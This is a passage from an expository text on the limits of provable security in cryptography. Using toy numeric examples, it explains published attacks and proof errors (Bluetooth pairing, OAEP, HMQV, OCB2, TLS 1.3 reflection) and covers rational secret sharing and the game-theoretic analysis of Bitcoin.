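A model can also fail by describing the protocol inaccurately. Bluetooth devices agree on a key through a process called pairing. Koblitz and Menezes explain how one version of pairing had a security proof but was still open to a simple attack.

The devices use an elliptic curve, a set of points (*x*, *y*) that satisfy an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1 modulo a prime, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Everyone starts from the same public point *P*. Alice's device picks a secret number *a* and sends *A* = *aP*, the result of adding *a* copies of *P*. Bob's device picks *b* and sends *B* = *bP*. Both can then compute *abP*, and its *x*-coordinate becomes their shared key.

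An intruder could replace *A* and *B* with points of her own, so the owner has to confirm the exchange. The devices swap random numbers, and each displays six digits computed from a hash of those numbers and the *x*-coordinates of *A* and *B*. If the two displays match, the owner presses OK.

In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof of security for Bluetooth's numeric comparison pairing. Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke the procedure in 2018. In their attack, an intruder intercepts the two devices' public keys, which are points on an elliptic curve, and changes only the *y*-coordinates, setting both to 0 before passing the points on. The numbers on the two displays still match because the hash that produces them does not cover the *y*-coordinates.

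The point (3, 10) lies on the curve above modulo 23, because 10² and 3³ + 3 + 1 both leave a remainder of 8. The altered point (3, 0) lies instead on *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 16. The formulas for adding points never use the last number in the equation, so a device that doesn't check the point computes with it as usual. On any such curve, adding a point with *y* = 0 to itself gives the "point at infinity", which acts as zero. If Bob's secret number is even, the copies of the point that he adds together all cancel in pairs. Many implementations represent the result as (0, 0), so his key is 0.

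The same happens to Alice if her number is even. Both numbers are even a quarter of the time, and then both devices use the key 0, which the intruder knows. Otherwise the devices get different keys and the pairing fails. If the owner keeps trying, the intruder has a 68 per cent chance of succeeding within four attempts.

Lindell's proof treated the curve as an abstract group, whose elements have no coordinates, so the hash in his version of the protocol covered the whole of *A* and *B*. Changing a *y*-coordinate would have made the displays differ with probability 0.999999. The theorem held for that protocol, but Bluetooth devices ran a different one. Hashing both coordinates, or checking that each received point satisfies the curve's equation, would have stopped the attack.

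Koblitz and Menezes conclude that proofs ignoring the details of a group have a worse record than proofs in the random oracle model. In this case, the simplification also changed what the devices had to check.

### Bringing leakage into the model

*Leakage-resilient cryptography* adds side channels to the security game. Designers don't have to predict whether the attacker will use a clock or a power meter. They let her choose any efficiently computable function of the secret key and see its value, up to a fixed total length. In some versions the device regularly refreshes its key, and the limit applies to each period separately. There has to be some limit, because otherwise she could ask for the whole key.

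A device might, for example, store 1,000 random bits instead of a 128-bit key. If an attacker learns 500 bits of information about them, about 2⁵⁰⁰ possibilities typically remain. The device can still use a suitable randomised method to condense the stored bits into a 128-bit key that looks random to the attacker. But computing with that key may leak information too, so full schemes are much more complicated.

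Koblitz and Menezes consider this model "woefully inadequate". A theorem may assume that no more than half the bits of a key leak, but they ask how anyone could be sure that every attack will stay within that limit. The amount that leaks depends on how the device is built and how close the attacker can get, which are both outside the protocol. Leakage-resilient schemes also tend to be slower and more complicated, which gives attackers more to exploit and makes practical countermeasures harder to add. They see no alternative to dealing with side channels case by case.

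Some researchers agreed that such limits are unrealistic and looked for assumptions that a laboratory could test. One approach starts from *masking*, a countermeasure that engineers already used. The device splits each secret bit into random shares whose XOR is the bit, and computes on the shares separately. In 2014 Alexandre Duc, Stefan Dziembowski and Sebastian Faust proved that masking protects a device if every measurement is noisy enough. Engineers can at least estimate the noise on a real chip.

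Suppose a measurement lets the attacker guess one share correctly 55 per cent of the time. With two shares, she guesses the secret bit correctly only 50.5 per cent of the time, because two wrong guesses cancel out. Distinguishing this from chance takes roughly 10,000 measurements, compared with 100 for an unmasked bit. With four shares it takes about 100 million. The attacker's work grows exponentially with the number of shares if the shares leak independently. Real circuits can violate this condition, for instance by overwriting one share with another in the same memory cell.

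François-Xavier Standaert, Olivier Pereira and Yu Yu proposed a more general test in 2013. They assumed that an evaluator who doesn't know the key can produce fake power recordings that nobody can tell from real ones. If so, an attacker learns nothing useful about the key from the real recordings. They suggested making the fakes by joining parts of two recordings. A year later Jake Longo and colleagues found a way to detect the join, which refuted the assumption for that method.

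This work answers part of Koblitz and Menezes's objection, because a laboratory can test these assumptions, and one of them failed. But a laboratory can test only the chips it has, with its own instruments and methods. An attacker with a better probe may get a clearer signal from the same chip, and the proof then does not cover her.

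## Wrong definitions, wrong proofs and the dispute over their value

Side channels defeat schemes whose definitions and proofs are sound on paper. In other cases, the definition of security leaves out a property that users rely on, or the proof contains a mistake.

### Claiming someone else's signature

The standard definition of a secure signature, from 1988, keeps the signer's public key fixed. In a *duplicate-signature attack*, the attacker takes an existing signature and creates a new public key under which it verifies.

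Koblitz and Menezes illustrate this with an online lottery. Each player signs a chosen number, and the winner collects the prize by producing a certified public key that verifies the signature. Suppose Alice picks 4 and signs it with the toy RSA key from earlier sections (modulus 33, private exponent 7), which gives 16. When 4 wins, Bob creates a key with modulus 77, public exponent 23 and private exponent 47. Raising 16 to the 23rd power and dividing by 77 leaves a remainder of 4, so Bob's key also verifies Alice's signature. If he gets the key certified and arrives first, he can collect her prize.

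With full-sized numbers, Bob builds his modulus from primes that make it easy to find the exponent he needs. He can't do this if every user must have the same public exponent. More randomness in keys helps the attacker here, although cryptographers usually expect it to improve security. Bob still can't sign anything under Alice's key, so RSA can meet the 1988 definition and still allow this attack. Koblitz and Menezes explain that people at the time thought of digital signatures as improved handwritten ones, and that nobody had a motive to claim another person's handwritten signature.

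The same gap nearly affected the web. Let's Encrypt issues certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached the right site, so it must confirm that each applicant controls the site's domain name. In an early draft of its protocol, ACME, the applicant signed a statement with her account key and posted the signature in the domain's DNS records, which only the domain's administrator can change. The server checked her signature on the statement and looked for it in the records.

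*Duplicate Signature Key Selection Attack in Let's Encrypt* (Ayer, 2015) describes how an attacker could exploit a signature that a site's real owner had already posted. Suppose that signature is 16 and the digest of the attacker's own statement is 5. She creates an account key with modulus 16 − 5 = 11 and exponent 1. Dividing 16 by 11 leaves 5, so the owner's signature is valid for her statement. The server treats the signature as hers, and she gets a certificate for a site she doesn't control. A key with exponent 1 is absurd because signing with it does nothing, but Let's Encrypt's server was written in Go, whose RSA software accepted such keys, and with more work she could have made a normal key.

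Ayer reported the problem on 11 August 2015, before browsers trusted Let's Encrypt's certificates. Let's Encrypt quickly stopped applicants from changing keys halfway through a check. The protocol's designers later replaced the posted signature with a hash of the account's public key and a random token. They had originally relied on a signature to identify the key that made it, which the standard definition of signature security doesn't guarantee.

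Definitions of encryption have had similar gaps. In the usual game, the adversary submits a whole message before receiving any of its ciphertext. Antoine Joux, Gwenaëlle Martinet and Frédéric Valette pointed out that a smart card may instead return each block as soon as it has encrypted it. CBC mode combines each message block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it. An attacker who has already seen that ciphertext block can choose her next message block to cancel it, and so feed any string she likes into the cipher. If she feeds in the same string twice, she gets the same ciphertext block twice, so she can tell this message from a random one. CBC therefore meets the usual definition but is insecure against this attacker. *Another look at security definitions* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2013) reports a surprising amount of uncertainty about which definitions are right.

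### Mistakes in proofs

A proof can fail because it relies on an unstated condition. To save time, a verifier can check many RSA signatures at once by multiplying them, cubing the result and comparing it with the product of the digests. Koblitz and Menezes describe a proof for this method that tacitly assumed the messages were all different. In the toy system, suppose the signer has signed only 4, with signature 16, and an attacker wants the verifier to accept 5. She changes the signature on 4 to 14, which is 5 × 16 modulo 33, and adds three copies of 5, each with the signature 1. The cube of 14 and the product 4 × 5 × 5 × 5 both equal 5 modulo 33, so the batch passes. The proof is valid if the verifier rejects repeated messages.

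**OAEP.** Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP, a way of padding a message before encrypting it with RSA or a similar function, in 1994. The sender picks a random string *r* and uses two hash functions, *G* and *H*, to compute

*s* = (*m* followed by zeros) ⊕ *G*(*r*) and *t* = *r* ⊕ *H*(*s*).

She then encrypts *s* and *t* together. The receiver reverses these steps and rejects the ciphertext if the zeros are missing.

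Cryptographers believed that Bellare and Rogaway had proved OAEP secure against attackers who can obtain decryptions. A reduction has to supply those decryptions without the private key, but in the random oracle model it can see every hash query the attacker makes. An attacker who builds a valid ciphertext from scratch must have asked for *G*(*r*) and *H*(*s*), because otherwise the padding zeros would almost never appear on decryption. The reduction can therefore look up *r* and *s* and recover the message.

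About seven years later, Shoup pointed out in *OAEP Reconsidered* that this argument fails once the attacker has the challenge ciphertext. The challenger asked for *G*(*r*) when creating it, so the attacker may be able to turn it into a new ciphertext with the same *r* without asking for *G*(*r*) herself. Suppose the message is 10, followed by two zeros, and *G*(*r*) is 0111, so *s* is 1111. She changes *s* to 1011 and adjusts *t* to keep *r* the same. The receiver computes 1011 ⊕ 0111 = 1100, which is the message 11 with its zeros intact. She asks for this decryption and flips the second bit back to get the original message. The reduction can't answer her query because *r* isn't in its records.

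This attack requires an encryption function that lets the attacker make such changes without decrypting. Shoup couldn't prove that one exists, but he constructed an artificial setting that contains one. This ruled out any proof that, like the original argument, treats the function as a black box. He also found that the 1994 paper had correctly proved a related property and then claimed, without proof, that it implied security against these attackers.

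Shoup proposed a repaired scheme, OAEP+, with a complete proof. By then OAEP with RSA was an industry standard, and its users turned out not to need the repair, because RSA's algebraic properties allow a different proof. Shoup showed this for public exponent 3, and *RSA–OAEP Is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, 2004) showed it for every exponent. Shoup describes this outcome as essentially an accident. The later reduction is loose, so it guarantees much less for a given key size than the original proof seemed to.

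**HMQV.** Both HMQV's proof and the protocol itself needed repair. Its predecessor, MQV, is a key agreement protocol that had no security proof when the NSA chose it to protect government information. *HMQV* (Krawczyk, 2005) reported several attacks on MQV and proposed a variant with a proof. In MQV, each party checks that the numbers it receives belong to the right group. Krawczyk left out this check, which can be slow, because his proof seemed not to need it.

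Menezes, in *Another Look at HMQV*, showed that without the check an attacker could recover a victim's long-term private key. Menezes had a stake in the matter because he had helped to design MQV, but anyone can verify the attack. In the toy group modulo 23, the legitimate numbers are the powers of 2. The number 22 is not one of them, and its powers alternate between 22 and 1. If an attacker sends 22 and the victim raises it to a secret exponent, the result is 22 if the exponent is odd and 1 if it is even. The attacker can tell which by testing both against a message that the victim authenticates with the resulting key. In larger systems she can often find numbers whose powers repeat every 3 steps, every 5 steps and so on, and use each to learn the exponent's remainder when divided by that number of steps. With enough remainders, she can work out the whole exponent. For example, an exponent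 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 must leave 8 when divided by 15.

Krawczyk's adversary model allowed every step of this attack, so the proof had to be wrong. Menezes dated the first version of his paper 27 June 2005, and by 5 July Krawczyk had conceded that one lemma relied on an unstated assumption that a number lay in the group. He restored the check for the one-message version of HMQV, and for the other versions whenever an attacker might learn a session's temporary secrets, but maintained that the basic protocol was secure without it.

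Koblitz and Menezes conclude that designers should think twice before removing a check that a proof doesn't use, since the check may stop attacks that the model omits. Requiring signers to include their public key in each message would likewise have stopped the standard duplicate-signature attacks, although the 1988 definition gives no reason to do so.

In 2004, Phillip Rogaway published OCB2, a fast method of encrypting and authenticating messages with a shared key. The standards body ISO adopted it in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) showed that an attacker who sees one suitable encryption can forge a message, however strong the underlying cipher is.

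For each message, OCB2 derives secret strings called masks, *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on. With a cipher *E*, it encrypts two full blocks *P*₁ and *P*₂ as

*C*₁ = *D*₁ ⊕ *E*(*D*₁ ⊕ *P*₁) and *C*₂ = *P*₂ ⊕ *E*(*D*₂ ⊕ λ),

where λ is a public code for the length of the last block. The authentication tag for a one-block message *P* is *E*(*P* ⊕ *D*₁ ⊕ *D*₂). Minematsu (2018), in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*, sets out the shortest version of the attack:

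1. The attacker gets the sender to encrypt a message whose first block is λ and whose second block she knows. Then *C*₁ = *D*₁ ⊕ *E*(*D*₁ ⊕ λ).
2. She sends the receiver the single block *C*₁ ⊕ λ with the tag *P*₂ ⊕ *C*₂, and reuses the sender's starting value so that the masks stay the same.
3. The receiver treats this block as the last one. He computes *E*(*D*₁ ⊕ λ), which equals *C*₁ ⊕ *D*₁, and recovers the message *D*₁ ⊕ λ.
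4. The correct tag for that message is *E*(*D*₁ ⊕ λ ⊕ *D*₁ ⊕ *D*₂) = *E*(*D*₂ ⊕ λ), which equals *P*₂ ⊕ *C*₂. The receiver accepts the forgery.

Rogaway's proof relied on a component that applies masks either on both sides of the cipher, as in *C*₁, or only before it, as in *C*₂. The component is secure only if nobody uses the same mask in both ways. Rogaway had stated this rule, but in the attack the sender uses *D*₁ in one way and the receiver uses it in the other. Minematsu traces the error to a step that the 2004 paper covered only briefly.

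Within two weeks, other cryptographers had extended the attack to decrypt messages. Masking the last block on both sides repairs the scheme and its proof with one extra XOR, but the repaired version can't exchange messages with the old one. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) reports that the responsible ISO working group had advised against any further use of OCB2 and that its removal from the standard was nearly complete. Although the attack doesn't affect the later OCB3, which Rogaway had recommended for years, Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying".

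### Why the mistakes lasted

Koblitz and Menezes list ten flawed proofs for schemes of practical importance, including those for OAEP and HMQV. The median delay before another paper explained the flaw was seven and a half years, going by the publication dates. Seven of the ten appeared at Crypto or Eurocrypt, the field's leading conferences.

They blame the way cryptographers publish. Authors and reviewers both rush to meet conference deadlines. Proofs often sit in appendices that reviewers aren't expected to read, and nobody builds a career on checking other people's work. The number of papers posted to the field's main preprint archive has also grown, from fewer than four a week in 2002 to 24 a week in 2018.

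In 2006 Bellare and Rogaway warned that many proofs had become "essentially unverifiable" and that a crisis of rigour might be near. They proposed a more systematic way to write proofs and demonstrated it with a security proof for triple encryption. Three years later, Peter Gaži and Ueli Maurer found a mistake in that proof.

The list doesn't show how common errors are, because nobody knows how many of the other proofs are correct. The errors also vary greatly in seriousness. XLS, a method of encrypting messages whose length isn't a multiple of the block size, was completely insecure and its designers withdrew it, while the authentication code CBC-MAC needed only a corrected proof with a weaker bound. Readers can't tell how serious an error is when they first learn of it, so Koblitz and Menezes advise assuming the worst until its consequences are known.

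### What a proof checker can verify

Software can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, and such a check would probably have caught the errors in all three schemes. For instance, the checker would have rejected OCB2's proof because it applied the theorem about the scheme's component without proving that no mask is ever used in both ways.

In 2006 two researchers announced that a program had produced essentially the Bellare and Rogaway proof for Full Domain Hash signatures. Koblitz and Menezes object that the program's version contained no reduction and didn't simulate the responses to the forger's requests, which is the difficult part of the original. Researchers later formalised the actual reductions.

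Checking a proof by machine doesn't show whether the theorem describes the system that people use. Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues wrote a verified implementation of TLS 1.2 in about 5,000 lines of code, including many details that handwritten proofs leave out. But the verification didn't cover timing, so it didn't rule out attacks like Lucky Thirteen.

TLS 1.3 provides a clearer case. It lets two parties who already share a key use it to start a connection. A machine-checked proof, an automated analysis with a simpler model and a set of handwritten proofs all covered this option. In March 2019, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found a *reflection attack* on it. Suppose two servers share a key, and either can open a connection to the other. When server A tries to contact server B, an intruder sends A's messages back to A. Server A answers them as if B had opened a connection, and the intruder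 sends those answers back to A too. Every check succeeds because A has the key. If A asks B to confirm that B has stored a backup, A may confirm its own copy instead.

The attack works because the same machine uses one key both to open connections and to answer them, so the intruder does not need to learn the key or break any cipher. None of the three kinds of analysis had properly covered this possibility, so using all three gave little extra protection here. Drucker and Gueron warn that automated tools can give incorrect or incomplete results if the model omits an assumption.

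AI systems make this limit more important, because they can write proofs that people struggle to read. A checker lets people trust such a proof without following it, provided they understand the statement it proves. That statement may be one line in pure mathematics, but a security theorem for TLS includes the whole protocol, the attacker's powers and the definition of a break. Someone still has to compare all of that with the software people run. Making formal proofs easier to write would remove many errors like the one in OCB2, but it could also make wrong models more convincing.

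### Whether to call it proof

Koblitz and Menezes's *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), first posted in 2004, began a long dispute about the value of security proofs. They argue that the word "proof" misleads outsiders, who take a proved theorem to be certain and expect a proof to be too technical for them to question. They prefer "argument", which invites people to check it, and want cryptographers to drop the term "provable security". They also accuse their colleagues of treating proofs as essential but errors in proofs as unimportant.

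Their later overview gives examples of this overconfidence. In the late 1990s, a few years before he found the gap in OAEP's security proof, Shoup wrote that a proof leaves an attacker only "a full-frontal attack on the underlying hard problem".

Koblitz and Menezes also argue that the desire for a proof can make a design worse. Rosario Gennaro, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin devised a signature scheme whose security proof does not use random oracles. Its public key consists of a modulus *n* and a number *t*, and a signature *s* on a message with digest *h* is valid if *s*ʰ leaves remainder *t* when divided by *n*. To claim someone else's signature, an attacker picks a new modulus and calculates the matching *t*. For example, if *s* is 16 and *h* is 3, she can choose *n* = 77 and publish *t* = 15. RSA signatures with a fixed exponent resist this attack, although their proof needs a random oracle.

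Several prominent cryptographers defended the method. Oded Goldreich responded with *On post-modern cryptography*. He credits rigorous proof with turning cryptography from an art into a science, and he accused the critics of not believing in scientific progress, a charge they deny. Jonathan Katz said that rejecting proofs in cryptography because they fall short of pure mathematics would be "snobbery at its purest". Ivan Damgård argued in *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography* that both theorists and practitioners often misunderstand what a theorem means for a real system.

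Bellare agrees with the critics more than the tone of the dispute suggests. In the 1990s he had already called "provable security" a misleading name, because cryptographers prove a reduction rather than the security of a scheme. He and Rogaway also promoted concrete bounds so that practitioners could see what a theorem guaranteed. In the quarrel over NMAC he defended his theorem but eventually corrected the estimate he had drawn from it.

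Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs force designers to be precise and rule out some kinds of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest. They add that difficulty in finding a proof can reveal a weakness in the design. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to tell the public. The critics have the better case on that question, because a bank that hears its software is provably secure is unlikely to ask about error messages or shared keys.

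Krawczyk gives the best defence of provable security in his reply to Menezes. He admits that cryptographers make mistakes and that no proof is stronger than its model, but points out that others can check a formal analysis, whereas an informal design may not even say which properties it should have. His own error supports this argument, since Menezes could use his specification of what the attacker was allowed to do to show that HMQV failed. Inoue and Minematsu could likewise identify the exact rule that OCB2 broke, which also showed how to repair it. But someone has to do the checking, and a published proof can discourage people from trying. Inoue and Minematsu note that most people trusted OCB2 because of its proofs.

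TLS offers a rough comparison of designing with and without proofs. Engineers designed the early versions, and cryptographers analysed them later. Attackers kept exploiting details that the analyses had left out (see the previous section). For TLS 1.3, the standards group asked researchers to examine drafts before finishing the protocol. Krawczyk and Hoeteck Wee designed a key exchange with a security proof, and the group based much of the new handshake on it. Cas Cremers and colleagues analysed a draft with a proposed addition and found that an attacker could impersonate a client, so the group changed the design before anyone depended on the protocol.

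This process missed the reflection attack, but the attack affects only parties who use one shared key in both roles, and they can avoid it by using a separate key for each direction. It is much narrower than the padding attacks on earlier versions. Proofs probably deserve part of the credit, but it is hard to say how much because the designers of TLS 1.3 also had two decades of published attacks to learn from.

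## Replacing the malicious attacker with a self-interested one

A security proof normally makes no assumptions about the attacker's motives. The scheme must withstand even an attacker who would spend a fortune to read a worthless message. *Rational cryptography* replaces this attacker with parties who deviate from a protocol only when doing so benefits them, so its proofs combine hardness assumptions with game theory.

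Katz, in *Bridging Game Theory and Cryptography*, calls the two viewpoints incomparable. The usual model has some honest parties and some arbitrarily malicious ones. In the rational model, no party is honest regardless of its interests, but the protocol doesn't have to stop parties from acting against their own interests. Katz also observes that a protocol that is completely fair against malicious parties gives rational ones no reason to deviate, regardless of their preferences. Assumptions about motives are therefore most useful where no such protocol exists. One example is an exchange between two parties who can't send their messages simultaneously, since whoever receives the decisive message first can stop participating.

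### Sharing a secret among selfish parties

*Secret sharing* splits a secret so that only a large enough group can recover it. Suppose a dealer splits the number 7 between Ann and Bob, working modulo 101. He picks a random slope, say 20, and draws the line 7 + 20*x*. Ann gets its value at 1, which is 27, and Bob gets its value at 2, which is 47. Together they can work out the line and its value at 0, which is the secret. Ann alone has only one point, and every possible secret has a line that passes through it. To require a larger group, the dealer uses a curve of higher degree.

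Designers usually assume that enough honest parties will reveal their shares. In *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, Halpern and Teague (2004) asked what happens if each party mainly wants to learn the secret and, secondarily, wants as few others as possible to learn it. Suppose three parties, one of them Ann, broadcast simultaneously, and all three shares are needed to recover the secret. If both of the others send their shares, Ann learns the secret even if she stays silent, and her silence keeps the others from learning it. If either of them doesn't send, she can't learn it whatever she does. Silence is never worse for her and sometimes better, so it *weakly dominates* sending. If the others reason the same way, nobody sends a share and nobody learns the secret.

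Adding rounds doesn't help if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody will reveal anything useful in that round, because no later cooperation depends on it. The previous round then becomes the last one that matters, and the same argument applies all the way back to the first. Halpern and Teague proved that no protocol with a commonly known limit on its length survives the repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies. Their result extends to fair exchange and joint computations, and all the standard protocols they found had such a limit.

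They avoided this problem by making the last round unpredictable. In the simplest version, each of three parties tosses a coin, sends its share only on heads, and then has to reveal the coin. If someone has cheated, the others stop for good. Otherwise, if the secret is still unknown, the dealer issues new shares and they try again. A party that tosses heads but withholds its share learns the secret alone only if both other coins landed heads, which has probability ¼. If learning the secret alone is worth 4, learning it together 3 and nobody learning it 1, cheating yields an average of ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 1 = 1.75, which is less than 3. If learning it alone were worth 12, cheating would yield 3.75, so the designer would have to make heads less likely.

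This version fails when exactly two coins land heads, because the party with tails receives both shares and learns the secret alone. Halpern and Teague had the parties combine their coins so that no one sends a share in that case. They also claimed that no solution exists for two parties, but Gordon and Katz found one in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited* (2006).

A later protocol by Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache, in *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks*, needs neither simultaneous messages nor a dealer who stays involved. For two parties it works roughly as follows:

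1. The dealer secretly picks a real round. Each round is the real one with probability β, if no earlier round was.
2. He gives Ann and Bob a list of random numbers each. (In practice each gets a short key that generates the list, and the other party can check every number.)
3. He gives Ann the secret plus Bob's number for the real round, and gives Bob the secret plus Ann's number for that round.
4. In each round Bob sends the next number on his list, then Ann sends hers. Each subtracts the number received from the masked secret.
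5. One round after the real one, a signal tells them that the previous result was the secret.

Suppose the secret is 7, the real round is the third, and Bob's list begins 50, 12, 88. Ann holds 95, which is 7 + 88. Each round she subtracts Bob's number from 95, so her first three results are 45, 83 and 7. She can't tell that 7 is right until the fourth round, and by then Bob has her third number and knows the secret too.

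Ann's best chance to cheat is to quit after receiving Bob's number and before sending her own. With probability β this is the real round and she gets *U*⁺, the payoff for learning alone. Otherwise she has to guess the secret, which is worth *U*_rand on average. If she follows the protocol she gets *U*, the payoff when both learn. Quitting doesn't pay if

β*U*⁺ + (1 − β)*U*_rand < *U*.

With *U*⁺ = 4, *U*_rand = 1 and *U* = 3, this becomes 4β + 1 − β < 3, so β must be below 2/3. The dealer could choose β = 1/2, which would make the real round the second on average. In general, β must be below (*U* − *U*_rand)/(*U*⁺ − *U*_rand), so a larger payoff from learning alone requires a longer protocol. If that payoff were 100, the limit would be 2/99, and the parties would need about 50 rounds on average.

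Fuchsbauer and colleagues also proved that outwardly following the protocol remains the best choice even if each party thinks there is a small chance the other will do something else entirely.

### What the proof assumes about preferences

The proof still needs a hardness assumption because the lists come from short keys. It now also needs behavioural assumptions, each of which can fail even if the cryptography is not broken.

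The dealer may underestimate how much Ann values learning the secret alone. If he sets β = 1/2 but learning it alone is worth 10 to her, quitting in the first round gives her ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5 instead of 3. So she quits, and half the time she alone learns the secret.

Ann may also be able to recognise the secret. If it is a password she can test, she will know when the real round arrives and quit then. Fuchsbauer and colleagues therefore assume that the parties have no other information about the secret.

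Or Ann may want something the model left out. When she quits, Bob outputs his result from the last completed round, which is usually wrong. Asharov and Lindell, in *Utility Dependence in Correct and Fair Rational Secret Sharing*, point out that a party may gain more from a rival's false belief than from learning the secret, for instance if acting on that belief would damage the rival's reputation. If Bob's error is worth 5 to Ann, she should quit immediately. The dealer can discourage this by adding rounds that Bob knows are fake, so that he outputs nothing if she quits during one of them. But the dealer has to know how much Ann values deceiving Bob to choose how many fake rounds to add.

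Ideally, a single protocol would work however much a party values learning alone. Asharov and Lindell proved that no such protocol exists for two parties, even with simultaneous messages. Part of their argument is that if *U*⁺ is large enough, a rational party's best plan is to break the protocol's fairness by any available means. A protocol that removes the incentive at every value of *U*⁺ must therefore defeat every efficient attack on fairness, including attacks by malicious parties. Richard Cleve's 1986 impossibility theorem rules out such a protocol when messages are not simultaneous.

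Asking the parties about their payoffs may not help. Asharov and Lindell note that a party may not know its own payoffs, and may gain by lying about them if it does. Micali and shelat raise another objection in *Purely Rational Secret Sharing*, that all earlier solutions relied on the players' beliefs about each other as well as their rationality. In a Nash equilibrium, Ann has a reason to follow the protocol only if she expects Bob to follow it. Micali and shelat's solution avoids this but requires a verifiable trusted channel.

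### A game between designer and attacker

The parties to a protocol may trust each other but worry about an outsider. *Rational Protocol Design* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2013) models this as a zero-sum game with two moves. The designer publishes a protocol, then the attacker reads it and chooses any efficient attack. She can take control of as many participants as she likes, but each one lowers her payoff.

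Garay and colleagues score an attack by comparing the protocol with an ideal service, as in universal composability, but they deliberately weaken the service. The simulator, which imitates the attack using the ideal service, may ask the service to reveal private inputs or change the result, and each request has a value. The real attacker earns that value only if no simulator could imitate her attack without making the request.

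Assuming a self-interested attacker gets around a known limit. When half or more of the participants may be corrupt, no protocol can in general guarantee a private computation that always delivers the right result to everyone. Garay and colleagues describe a protocol that is fully secure while fewer than half the parties are corrupt and still gives correct results when more are. Suppose ten parties run it, each costs 3 to corrupt, and the attacker values a breach of privacy at 14. Corrupting one to four parties costs her money and gains her nothing, while corrupting five costs 15 and earns 14. She does best by corrupting no one, although the model doesn't limit how many parties she could corrupt. The result holds whenever a breach of privacy is worth less to her than the cost of corrupting half the parties, provided she chooses which ones to corrupt before the protocol starts.

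If the attacker values a breach of privacy and a false result at 100 each, then for some computations every protocol leaves her a profitable attack. The designer can still limit the profit. With two parties, the protocol can pick at random who receives the result first, so an attacker who controls one of them can cheat only half the time. If each breach is worth 10 and corrupting a party costs 3, she makes at most 10/2 − 3 = 2, and for some computations no protocol can limit her to less. Under the usual definition, this protocol is insecure, and so is one that lets her cheat every time, with no distinction between them.

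*SoK* (2019), a survey of game-theoretic tools for cryptocurrency security, objects that the framework leaves out irrational attackers and that its list of breaches may be incomplete. Garay and colleagues partly deal with incomplete lists by assigning an infinite payoff to any attack that the listed breaches can't reproduce, so a protocol open to such an attack never counts as secure. The objection about irrational attackers is harder to answer, because someone determined to read the ten parties' data will corrupt five of them even at a loss.

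### Bitcoin without an honest majority

Bitcoin records payments in a chain of blocks. *Miners* compete to add the next block by solving a hash-function puzzle by trial and error, and the winner earns new coins plus fees from the payments in the block. Everyone accepts the longest chain, so a coalition with most of the computing power could outpace the others and replace recent blocks. Earlier security proofs therefore assumed that honest miners control a majority of the computing power.

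That premise is about how miners behave, and sceptics asked why it should hold, since large groups of them could in principle join forces. In *But Why Does It Work?* (2018), Badertscher, Garay and colleagues knew of no profit-seeking attack that had split the chain or seriously slowed it, and they tried to explain this with rational protocol design. In their model, a miner's payoff is the value of the coins earned, converted into ordinary money, minus the cost of the puzzle attempts. If a block earns 3 coins and costs $25,000 to mine, mining makes a profit at $10,000 a coin and a loss at $8,000.

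They proved that with a fixed reward per block and no fees, no coalition of miners gains by deviating from the protocol, however large it is. The assumption that miners want to maximise their revenue can then entirely replace the assumption of an honest majority. If mining is also profitable on average, the remaining miners have a reason to keep mining.

The guarantee does not hold for arbitrary transaction fees, so users have to rely on an honest majority again. If a few payments carry much higher fees than the rest, a coalition with, say, two thirds of the computing power can maintain two branches of the chain, include the high-fee payments in both, and cash out its rewards from each. The guarantee holds again if enough payments carry the maximum fee. Badertscher and colleagues suggest a rule that fixes the total fees in each block, which would matter more as the reward in new coins shrinks.

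The model's central premise is that attackers care only about what they earn and spend as miners. It also treats miners and users as separate groups. These assumptions exclude a miner who buys something with bitcoin and then rewrites the chain to take the payment back, as well as one who has bet on the price falling. Both could make money from an attack that the model counts as unprofitable. So the theorem explains well why block rewards don't tempt miners to cheat, but it is only weak evidence that nobody has a reason to attack. It also assumes a fixed puzzle difficulty, while the real system adjusts it.

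### Equilibrium for players with limited computing power

All these results need a notion of equilibrium, but the standard one fits badly because it ignores limits on computation. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) illustrates the problem with a guessing game. Player 1 picks a number, applies a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, such as the one in RSA, and sends the result. Player 2 wins by naming the original number. In standard game theory, player 2 always wins in every Nash equilibrium because a correct answer always exists, even though no efficient player can find it when the numbers are of realistic size.

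Cryptographers therefore use a *computational Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another efficiently computable strategy. In the guessing game, the players are in such an equilibrium when both choose at random.

This definition still allows empty threats, as ordinary Nash equilibrium does. Katz gives the example of a buyer who vows to refuse a high price. If the seller believes her, he charges the low price, and neither gains by changing strategy alone. But if he charged the high price anyway, the buyer would get a payoff of 1 by buying and 0 by refusing, so she would buy. Game theorists exclude such cases by requiring *subgame perfection*, which means the strategies must form an equilibrium after every possible sequence of moves.

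Players with limited computing power can't meet that requirement. For any message in the guessing game, some short, fast program has the right answer written into it, so whatever strategy player 2 uses, another program does better against that message. The dispute over NMAC involved programs of the same kind. Requiring a strategy to do well only against most messages is too lenient. Suppose both players get 2 if both send 0, and both lose 2 if only one does. If both choose at random among the other numbers, their strategies pass the lenient test because 0 never comes up. Yet player 1 should send 0, because player 2 would then prefer to answer 0 and gain 2 rather than lose 2.

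Gradwohl and colleagues proposed a *threat-free* equilibrium, which lies between these two requirements. It rules out a strategy only if some player would gain by departing from it, assuming play then continues without empty threats. A program with the answer written in does no harm under this definition, because its success hurts player 1, who has no reason to trigger it.

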